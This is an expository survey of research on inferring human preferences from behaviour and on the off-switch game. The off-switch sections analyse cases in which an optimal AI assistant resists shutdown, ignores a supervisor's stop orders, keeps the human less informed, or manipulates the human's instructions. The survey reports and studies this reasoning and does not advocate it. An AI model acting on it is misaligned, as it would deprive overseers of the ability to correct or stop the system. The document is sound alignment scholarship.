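Preferring simple explanations might not stop a robot from accepting absurd ones, even though it seems contrived to say that someone wants tea and always picks what they want least. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure.

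Any program that specifies a person's planner and reward function also determines their policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Adding "and the person wants nothing" or "and the person wants to do whatever this policy does" to that shortest program takes only a few more lines, so both explanations are close to the minimum length. If the robot's prior halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit of program, an absurd explanation that is 20 bits shorter than the sensible one starts out about a million times as probable. No observation can change this ratio, because both explanations fit the behaviour perfectly.

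Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. It would have to include the details of human bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that the behaviour alone doesn't determine the explanation.

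The reversed explanation is a problem even if this conjecture is false. A programmer can turn "wants coffee and picks the best" into "wants tea and picks the worst" just by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner. The two programs are almost the same length, so comparing their simplicity hardly helps to distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

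These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but they would need to know that explanation already.

### Telling mistakes from wishes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano also gives the robot unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The robot only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

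Christiano points out that a more accurate model of a person leads only to better imitation. A perfect model of someone who burns the milk every third morning will burn it just as often. To do better than the person, a robot needs a model that identifies burning the milk as a mistake. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". The usual machine learning methods can't supply it because they reward accurate predictions, and "burns the milk by mistake" and "likes burnt milk" lead to the same predictions.

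He accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe more ordinary mistakes in modelling a person. A robot may be wrong about what someone can do, what they know, or what they are planning. For example, suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. A robot that assumes they knew it was closed would conclude that they wanted a walk, not a drink.

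In their main example, Steinhardt and Evans compare two models of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The first model assumes she is noisily rational. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so a rational person who cared about the paper would write it on the first day. After six days of waiting, this model assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring. When she finishes on the ninth day, it treats the whole sequence as noise, and the probability returns to roughly its original value. The second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs, which makes people put off things they care about. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring. A robot using the noisily rational model might have removed the paper from her calendar on the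 sixth day.

A robot can also predict someone's behaviour well while getting their goals badly wrong. Suppose a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model that includes the real goal should be right every day, but a few small errors elsewhere could make it less accurate than the first model. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the model with the real goal would also predict details, such as how the person goes about the task. They think this is reasonable, but note that researchers once expected language models built on grammatical structure to predict better than models that treat text as a chain of words, and the grammatical models did not.

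### Assumptions from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as robots, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. One such assumption might be that a person who swears at burnt milk didn't want it burnt. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would let a robot infer the rest.

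Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might also help to infer what they want. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but her opponent Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he probably will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Anyone who could read her decision algorithm could see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, as long as they knew which part of the algorithm represented each.

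Asking Alice what she wants would not avoid the problem entirely, because what people say is also behaviour. A robot needs a model of human behaviour to tell whether "I'd love some tea" expresses a wish or is just polite.

According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a method for inferring rewards must either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from data. The paper takes the second approach and uses supervised learning, training on examples of behaviour labelled with the reward function behind them. Someone therefore has to know the rewards behind some of the behaviour before training starts, and outside assumptions enter through these examples.

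Stuart Russell hopes that cognitive science will keep pace with AI. Christiano can imagine that enough progress in cognitive science would answer the question of what the human brain optimizes, but he thinks it more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. If there is a principled answer, he suspects it is something like "reproductive success", which no one wants an assistant to pursue.

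### How far small errors spread

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022) study this for an algorithm with unlimited data in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They count a wrong model as harmless if the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one.

By this test, a robot that assumes perfect rationality can tolerate no error in that assumption. This fits the 2016 grid experiment, in which robots that expected perfection learned less than robots that expected some mistakes. The noisily rational model tolerates much more error. It gives the right optimal policies as long as the person picks the best action more often than any other in every state, even if their mistakes don't follow the exponential formula. But if the inferred reward function must also rank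 all the other policies correctly, the model can tolerate only a wrong value of β.

None of the standard models of human behaviour is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about how actions affect the world. Suppose someone values instant coffee at 1 and cold brew at 1.9, but cold brew takes a day to make. If their discount factor is 0.5 per day, cold brew is worth only 0.95 to them today, so they make instant. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that they value cold brew at no more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so it will refuse to spend 0.2 on a ready-made bottle that would leave them 0.7 better off. Skalse and Abate require the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, and they expect a nearly right discount factor to give nearly right policies.

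In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming that everyone was noisily rational did far more damage than the irrationality itself. When the robot had the correct model of a person's irrationality, some kinds made the reward easier to infer. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a much larger one is too far away for them to take into account. A robot that models the person as noisily rational infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

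*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging one is that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a huge error in the inferred θ. Suppose people with one unusual θ are a billion times likelier than the model predicts to pour a particular amount of water, to within a trillionth of a litre. This affects only about one in a thousand of their pours, so the model is almost right about them. But when a robot sees someone pour that amount, it should conclude that the person has the unusual θ, and with this model it doesn't.

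Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match exactly the actions that the robot happened to see. For better-behaved people, they prove that

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2 / c) × E[ D(π* ‖ π̃) ]

Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter and θ* the true one, π̃ is the human model, π* is how the person really behaves, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes nearby values of θ. The main condition, log-concavity, roughly means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Many natural biases satisfy it, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

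The bound is weak when c is small. Suppose a person values coffee 1 unit more than tea. With β = 1, the model predicts that they will choose coffee on 73% of mornings, but they choose it on 78% because the coffee tin is closer. The robot infers a difference of ln(0.78/0.22) ≈ 1.27, so the error is modest. If the model predicts coffee 99% of the time and the person chooses it 99.9% of the time, the robot infers a difference of 6.9 instead of 4.6. When people almost never make mistakes, their rate of mistakes is weak evidence of how strong their preferences are.

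Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who overestimated their control, or who were still learning. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The researchers then tried to infer the pad's position from how the players flew. The error in the inferred position shrank steadily as the human model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people really played, and small errors in the model never led to large errors in the inferred position.

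This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns only one unknown number in one game. The theory also assumes that the demonstrations determine a single θ once the human model is right, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Finally, the theory bounds the error in θ but not the reward the robot loses as a result, and in an unfavourable environment that loss can be large even when the error is small.

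*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the behaviour model is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own, so a robot can get a definite answer with no sign that anything is wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. If an expert's behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one, then with enough data the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the expert does.

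The 2026 paper also confirms that a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. Rescaling can still change what the robot does if it already knows part of the reward function. If the person's β is 2 and the robot assumes 1, the robot will think that coffee is worth 2 more than tea when the real difference is 1. If it knows that the trip to the shop for coffee lowers the person's reward by 1.5, it will still make the trip, and the person will end up 0.5 worse off than with tea.

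### Literal and pedagogic people

A designer also has to decide whether the robot should expect people to teach it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calls a human pedagogic if they take into account what the robot will infer from their actions, and a robot pragmatic if it expects this and interprets the actions accordingly. A literal human pursues the goal without considering what the robot will infer, and a literal robot assumes the human is literal.

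In one of their simulations, H wants soup but R believes that H wants salad. At one point H waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot takes this as evidence for soup, because a pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A literal robot sees the same actions and doesn't work out the recipe. With four possible recipes, the pairs succeeded this often:

| β of the human | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
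|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| ∞ | 71% | 100% |

In these simulations, the human always behaved as the robot expected. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching. In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human walks on grass and pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

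Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees the human walk on the pavement. A literal robot lowers its belief that grass is allowed to one third, and a pragmatic robot lowers it to zero. Now suppose that crossing the grass is worth 3 if it is allowed and −1 if it isn't, and staying on the pavement is worth 0. The literal robot still crosses, because 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 is positive, but the pragmatic robot does not. The expected rewards are:

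| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with shared rewards, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic human as with a literal one. With a literal human, it does at least as well as the pragmatic robot, because its policy is a best response to that human. In the table, the literal robot with the pedagogic human earns 1.00, and the pragmatic robot with the literal human earns 0.75.

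"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" concludes that it may be safer to build literal robots. Its theorem alone does not establish this, because it compares two robots working with different people, and a designer chooses only the robot. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot earns more reward on average than the literal one when more than a third of people teach.

Milli and Dragan's stronger evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group was paid only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. Milli and Dragan then had literal and pragmatic robots infer the reward function from the routes.

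As expected, the pragmatic robot did worse than the literal one with people who were not teaching. But it also did slightly worse with people who were teaching, although this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where the teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better.

One reason is that many people in the teaching group didn't behave like the model of a teacher. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70.0% of them, whereas the literal model better described 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot should still have been the more accurate of the two, so they attributed the rest of its disadvantage to other, unidentified differences between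 real teachers and the model.

A more accurate human model did not help the pragmatic robot. Milli and Dragan give an example of how a model can predict people better but be worse for inferring what they want. Adapted to a kitchen, the example gives a robot data on three coffee lovers and six tea lovers. A third of each group began by boiling the kettle, and everyone else began with something that revealed their preference. If the robot's model has these exact frequencies, seeing someone boil the kettle leaves its belief that they want tea at the initial 50%. A model in which two thirds of tea lovers begin with the kettle predicts the data less well, but it raises that belief to 67%, which matches the data because two of the three people who boiled the kettle were tea lovers.

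The less accurate model does better here only because its error offsets a wrong prior. Two thirds of the people in the data prefer tea, but the robot assumes that half do. With the correct prior, the accurate model would be better at both prediction and inference.

### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

Expecting people to act literally can also leave them unable to correct the robot. In the block-building example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the side is the only good place for H's next block if H wants shape A, but one of two good places if H wants shape B. If a literal robot starts with a belief b in A, a block at the side changes that belief to

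b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an inference ceiling, because the robot's belief cannot go higher even if it assumes that H is perfectly rational. A robot that starts at 0.25 can reach only 0.4, so H cannot stop it from building B. A ceiling appears whenever every good move for the true goal is also a good move for some other goal. If the two goals have exactly the same good moves, the robot learns nothing about which one is the true goal.

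To see how teaching removes the ceiling, suppose that each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1. H imagines a literal robot that usually, but not always, makes the move it thinks best. With b = 0.25 and β = 1 for the imagined robot, H can expect these rewards:

| | H puts the block at the side | H puts the block on top |
|---|---|---|
| H wants A | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| H wants B | 1.20 | 1.76 |

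An H who wants B now has a reason to put the block on top, since this makes it clearer to the robot what to do next. Only an H who wants A still prefers the side. If a pragmatic robot expects H to reason like this and never make a mistake, it becomes certain that H wants A when it sees a block at the side, however low its nonzero prior for A was.

The result depends on H noticing fairly small differences. If the pragmatic robot assumes that H has a β of 3, its belief in A rises from 25% to only 67%, and with a β of 1, to only 40%. The result also requires the imagined robot to make occasional mistakes. If it always made its best move, it would build B whatever H did, and H would have no reason to prefer one move to the other.

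Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game "action-separable" when one round of this reasoning is enough. In these games, each goal has its own set of best signals, which no other goal shares, and sending a signal never lowers the reward. H and R then do as well as if R had known θ from the start. The paperclip game isn't in this class, because an H with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to teach R, and three choices cannot distinguish every value of θ.

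Their reply to critics of pragmatic robots is that these robots give people more control even when the human model is wrong, and the block example fits this. Suppose 25% of people want A, the rest want B, and nobody tries to teach the robot. The literal robot builds the right shape for 75% of people, and the pragmatic robot for only 62.5%, because half of those who want B put a block at the side and get A. The pragmatic robot therefore does worse on average, as Milli and Dragan would predict. But the literal robot builds B for everyone, so a person who wants A has no way to get it, whereas a person who wants B and gets A from the pragmatic robot can put the block on top next time.

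## When an optimal assistant lets itself be switched off

A person who can't get a robot to build the right shape might still be able to switch it off, if the robot lets them. But staying on helps a robot achieve almost any goal. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot with a goal and some ability to plan therefore has a reason to stay on, even without an instinct for self-preservation.

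In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether a robot R that plays an assistance game with a human H has a reason to leave its off switch alone. R is considering an action worth U to H. H knows U, but R has only a probability distribution over U. R moves first and has three options.

| R's choice | What H can do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | Nothing | U |
| Propose the action and wait | Allow it, or switch R off | U if H allows it, otherwise 0 |
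| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |

Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses H, such as disabling the switch. Waiting is the game's version of deference.

### Why waiting pays

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure R's incentive to wait, Δ, as the expected reward from waiting minus the expected reward from the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[ π(U) × U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

π(U) is the probability that H allows an action worth U. A rational H allows the action if U is at least zero and otherwise switches R off, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. By Theorem 1, Δ is then never negative. It is positive whenever R thinks the action could be either good or bad.

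Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. A perfect H allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that H prevents.

The result resembles a theorem in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value. R learns from H's verdict whether U is positive, so it can act only when U is positive, instead of having to act in both cases or in neither. Waiting still helps even if R is 99.9% sure that the action is good, although the gain is then only 0.04.

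R has reason to let H switch it off because H's decision depends on U. If lightning disabled R one time in ten, regardless of what R was about to do, leaving itself exposed would be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and R would do better to protect itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about requests. A request to shut down is a credible signal of what H wants, so an agent that cares about H's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between complying and trying to avoid the order, while an agent that cares little about them has no such reason to comply.

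Earlier work had tried to produce the same behaviour in agents with a fixed reward function. In 2015, Soares and colleagues looked for agents that were corrigible, meaning they would accept correction or shutdown even when their design was faulty. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach achieved was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which models shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, lists three requirements: people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks nor forces the shutdown, and it does its job well the rest of the time. If H is rational, optimal play in the off-switch game satisfies all three.

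If R is certain of U, it has no incentive to let H switch it off. Waiting for a perfect H then earns as much as R's own best choice, and waiting for an imperfect H earns less. But R can know θ and still be uncertain of U, because H may know something about the world that R doesn't.

### Humans who make mistakes

Now suppose that H gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting is worth

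0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.1 × ε × 40 = 9 − 13ε

This is more than 5 only if ε is below 4/13, or about 31%. The limit falls quickly as R becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Probability R gives the bad case | Acting at once | Waiting | R waits only if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 9 − 13ε | 31% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 − 10.3ε | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 9.99 − 10.03ε | 0.4% |

A person who errs one time in ten can therefore stop the first robot but not the second. A robot that assigns a very low probability to the bad case will conclude that an order to stop is more likely to be a mistake than a warning.

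Sometimes we don't want an assistant to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler would be very bad at judging whether something was wrong, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

The example so far assumes that H is equally unreliable about good and bad actions. A noisily rational H makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 0.05, H stops the action worth +10 on 38% of occasions but allows the one worth −40 on only 12%. Waiting is worth about 5.13, so R still waits, even though H blocks good actions more often than the 31% limit would allow. Theorem 2 covers noisily rational humans when R's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

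Δ = σ² × E[ π′(U) ] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope π′(U) is the rate at which H's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value. P(correction) is the probability that H overrides what R would have done alone. The second term is what R would lose if those corrections were random, like the lightning. The first term is what R gains because H's corrections depend on the action's value. If μ is 5 and σ is 15, as in the main example, and H is perfectly rational, the first term is about 5.7 and the second is about 1.8. Waiting is then worth about 3.8 more than acting, close to the 4 in the example.

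Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about the shape of R's belief and the pattern of H's mistakes. They show that R's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, its average value G if good, its average loss L if bad, and H's error rate in each case. R should prefer waiting to acting if

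(1 − p) × L × P(H stops a bad action) > p × G × P(H stops a good action)

The left side is the harm H prevents, and the right side is the benefit H blocks. In the main example, suppose H allows every good action but fails to stop half of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 9 − 2 = 7, so R waits. If H instead stops every bad action but also half of the good ones, waiting is worth 4.5 and R bypasses H. An optimal robot will thus defer to a careless supervisor but may bypass a nervous one, which is awkward because a person who distrusts a robot is likely to be nervous.

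Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken human as a rational one trying to minimize their own reward. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find this counterintuitive and instead model a human who is bad at telling similar options apart. H first sends R a set of choices, such as preferences between risottos with different amounts of butter. R uses a machine learning model to estimate H's tastes, then decides whether to make a new recipe, propose it to H or stay with the old one. They again find that R leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what H wants. They also find that H has no incentive to lie about the choices.

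Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how uncertain R should be by simulating a designer who knows how tastes vary among customers and gets a noisy reading of each customer's U. R produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but produce less value, and the loss was greater when R had more actions to choose from.

R can lose more by being overconfident than by being underconfident. Suppose H errs 10% of the time. If the true chance of the bad case is 10% but R believes it is 1%, R acts and earns 5, when it could have earned 7.7 by waiting. If the true chance is 1% but R believes it is 10%, R waits and earns 8.87, when it could have earned 9.5 by acting. Overconfidence loses 2.7 here and underconfidence about 0.6, so a designer who can't tell which prior is right has a reason to choose the less confident one.

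### Longer games and costly questions

The original game lasts one round, and asking H carries no penalty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes these assumptions one at a time.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and R has two actions, a and b. Each use of a is worth −1 and each use of b is worth +1, but R does not know this. R proposes a, and H tells it to shut down. In a one-round game, R would lose nothing by obeying. With 99 rounds left, R does better to stay on, do nothing this round and propose b in the next. As long as R has other promising ideas, it learns from a shutdown order only that its last idea was bad.

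Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting H answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut off". H can then reject the action a without ending the game. If H orders a shutdown anyway, R can infer that none of its other options are worth taking either, so it has no reason to stay on. Extra rounds also give R other ways to learn about θ, and the fully updated deference objection starts from this point.

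In a long game, R may propose a whole plan instead of a single action, and people find plans harder to judge. H might shut down a good plan one time in ten, which would be enough for a confident R to start ignoring shutdown orders. One remedy is for H to approve only plans in which R asks before each step, but the number of questions then grows with the length of the task.

If each question lowers H's reward by c, waiting for a perfect H in the main example is worth 9 − c. R asks only if c is below 4, or below 0.4 if it gives the bad case a 1% probability. So an optimal R will sometimes act without asking, even though it is uncertain. Freedman and Gleave point out that a robot that always asked whether to shut down, even before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate, would be safe but practically useless.

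They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. A robot that asks only when it has real doubts, and still stops when someone tells it to, isn't strictly corrigible, but it may be a better assistant. In their examples, a robot that disobeys a shutdown order tends to pause or look for another option rather than carry out the action H has just rejected. Gleave adds that asking less often is desirable only if R's uncertainty is calibrated, so that actions it considers 90% likely to be good are good about 90% of the time.

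### What only one player knows

In the original game, H knows everything relevant that R knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. It finds that R can still have a reason to bypass H, even when H is perfectly rational and asking H carries no penalty.

In their file deletion game, H wants R to delete some files. H's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only H knows which. R has code that works on only one version. It is equally likely to be legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0, and only R knows which. The table shows what running the code is worth. Not running it is worth 0.

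| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose R always waits. On version 1.0, H expects the code to be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and switches R off. On version 2.0, H expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and lets R go ahead. Over the four equally likely cases, the average reward is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

In the optimal pair of policies, R runs legacy code at once and waits only if the code is modern. H decides as before. The average is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

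R gains by not asking about legacy code because H's answers would be wrong every time. On version 1.0, H would stop code that works, for fear that it is modern code, and on version 2.0, H would allow code that fails. From R's position, H behaves like the reward-minimizing human in the model of Wängberg and colleagues. Here H is perfectly rational and acts this way for lack of information, whereas the same behavior looked artificial in their model as a picture of irrationality.

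Garber and colleagues prove that if R's observations add nothing to what H knows about the situation, there is an optimal pair in which R always waits. They also prove that if H's observations add nothing to what R knows, there is an optimal pair in which R never waits. Between these extremes, R does not always defer more as H learns more. One variant of the game has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

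| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If H sees only the first digit of the version number, R should always wait. H then allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average reward is 6/6 = 1. If H sees the whole number, R should run type A code without asking and wait only with type B code. H stops type B code on version 1.0, where it would do serious damage, and allows it otherwise. The average reward rises to 8/6 = 4/3. If R still always waited, the average would rise only to 7/6.

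The problem disappears if R can tell H everything it has seen. In the first game, R could name the type of code and always wait, and the pair would earn 2. Limited communication may make R wait less often, even though better communication can't lower the pair's expected reward. For any number of possible messages, Garber and colleagues construct a game in which adding one more takes R from always waiting to almost never waiting.

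They find similar effects when H infers nothing from R's decision to wait. In that case, better information can even reduce the reward, which could give R a reason to keep H less informed.

### Two objections from decision theory

Theorem 1 was meant to follow from the idea that free information is worth having. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that a robot might still not defer, because it may not value learning or may not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

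The first objection concerns the theorem about free information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967:

Σₑ P(e) × max E[ f | e ] ≥ max E[ f ]

Each e is something the agent might learn, and the maximum is over its available options f. The agent chooses after learning e on the left side and before learning it on the right. Learning first can't do worse on average, since the agent could always stick with its original choice. The proof assumes that learning is free, that the agent maximizes expected reward, and that it is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

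Some decision theories reject the second of these assumptions. One is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. An agent using it values a gamble by starting with the reward of the worst outcome, then adding the increase in reward from each outcome to the next better one. Each increase is multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected reward. If r(p) = p², the agent gives extra weight to the bad outcomes.

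Suppose such an agent, with r(p) = p², is considering an action worth 20 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting at once scores

−10 + 0.9² × 30 = 14.3

H offers a free opinion that is wrong 10% of the time. If H says no, the agent will think the action equally likely to be good or bad. It will then score the action at −10 + 0.5² × 30 = −2.5 and do nothing. Listening first therefore leads to 20 with probability 0.81, 0 with probability 0.18 and −10 with probability 0.01, which scores

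−10 + 0.99² × 10 + 0.81² × 20 ≈ 12.9

The agent prefers not to hear H's opinion, although asking carries no penalty and the agent could still choose any action afterwards. It expects that a mistaken "no" would lead it to give up a good action. An agent that maximized expected reward would act whatever H said, so it would expect a reward of 17 whether or not it heard the opinion. Neth notes that agents which use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones and dislike ambiguity can also avoid information.

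This part of the objection doesn't count against optimal play, since all three standards require R to maximize expected reward. But it matters to designers who want a more cautious robot, like the one that planned for the worst case when it met lava, because making R averse to risk may remove its reason to defer to the human.

Good's last assumption is harder to defend. Exact updating is NP-hard, so it is generally infeasible in large cases, and even a powerful robot could at best approximate it. A sensible robot would also recognize that its own updating might go wrong. Neth argues that if the robot gives this any probability at all, maximizing expected reward will require it to refuse free information in some situations.

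Neth's second objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian. He uses an example from Russell in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, Rob thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. Both figures are double those in the main example above, and Rob can again tolerate an error rate of at most 4/13 from Alice.

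In Neth's version, Rob is more confident and expects a value between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer fails to reflect her preferences with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice's answer might mislead him because the line is noisy, she is being polite, or she is deceiving herself about what she wants. If designers made Rob ignore these possibilities, his poor grasp of human psychology would make him do badly at many tasks.

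The arithmetic is the same as for a human who makes mistakes, a case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied. Neth adds a distinction between learning and deferring. A robot that defers has to do what Alice says, whereas a robot that learns can hear her answer and then ignore it. At ε = 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Learning is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book the hotel even if she says no. Good's theorem guarantees that Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, but it doesn't guarantee that he will let her switch him off.

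One reply is that Rob is right to book if her refusal is probably a mistake. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the game was attractive because people find it hard to write down the right reward function. If deference depends on the prior, they need to write down a good prior over reward functions instead, which is presumably just as hard.

Another reply is that failures to defer might be very rare. Neth answers that a single failure could be catastrophic if it is irreversible, and cites Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. He also sees no good reason to expect failures to be rare, since people send misleading signals all the time. He concludes that anyone hoping to prove that AI will defer faces a dilemma, because real systems may not satisfy the strong assumptions needed for strong guarantees, and little follows from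 weaker assumptions that cover more systems.

### Stopping at the right time without obeying

An off switch is meant to make R stop both when it ought to and when H says so. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separate these two purposes. They call R "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever doing so would make H better off on average, given what H has observed. A shutdown aligned R may also shut down when it doesn't need to. They prove that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned under four conditions.

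| Condition | An example of how it could fail |
|---|---|
| R can tell from its observations exactly what H values | R still isn't sure whether H prefers coffee |
| R's own decision settles whether it shuts down | R has passed work on to other programs that keep running |
| H never asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be better | H presses the button by accident |
| R knows everything H has observed, apart from H's values | H has seen smoke coming from the kettle, and R has not |

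These conditions are demanding. The first requires R to know what H wants, whereas in the off-switch game R deferred because it did not. The file deletion game fails the fourth condition because only H can see the version number.

Even when the conditions hold, R may disobey. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the opposite of the instruction they would otherwise have given, and then does the opposite of what they say. The conversation ends exactly when the user would have wanted, so the chatbot is shutdown aligned. But if the user changed and wanted the chatbot simply to obey, this policy would be worth −1, while shutting down would be worth 0.

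They therefore define a stricter property, shutdown instructability. R must obey every request to shut down. It must also make sure H is vigilant, meaning H asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse. And it must be possible to turn R off without leaving H worse off than a neutral baseline, since otherwise R could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A shutdown-aligned R has a weaker form of this property if, among other things, it remains uncertain whether H wants it to stop. R can hardly be that uncertain if it knows exactly what H values.

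In another example, optimal play leads R to manipulate H instead of obeying. H has one of three preferences and reports it to R. R believes that manipulating H would shift each report by one place, from the first preference to the second and so on. It manipulates H, corrects for the shift and expects to earn more than 2/3. If manipulation doesn't shift this particular H's reports, the correction makes R misread accurate reports, and it earns −2/3. A robot that leaves H alone and follows the report earns 2/3 in both cases. A CIRL agent chooses between these policies according to its prior probability that manipulation shifts H's reports.

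### Ignoring the switch rightly and wrongly

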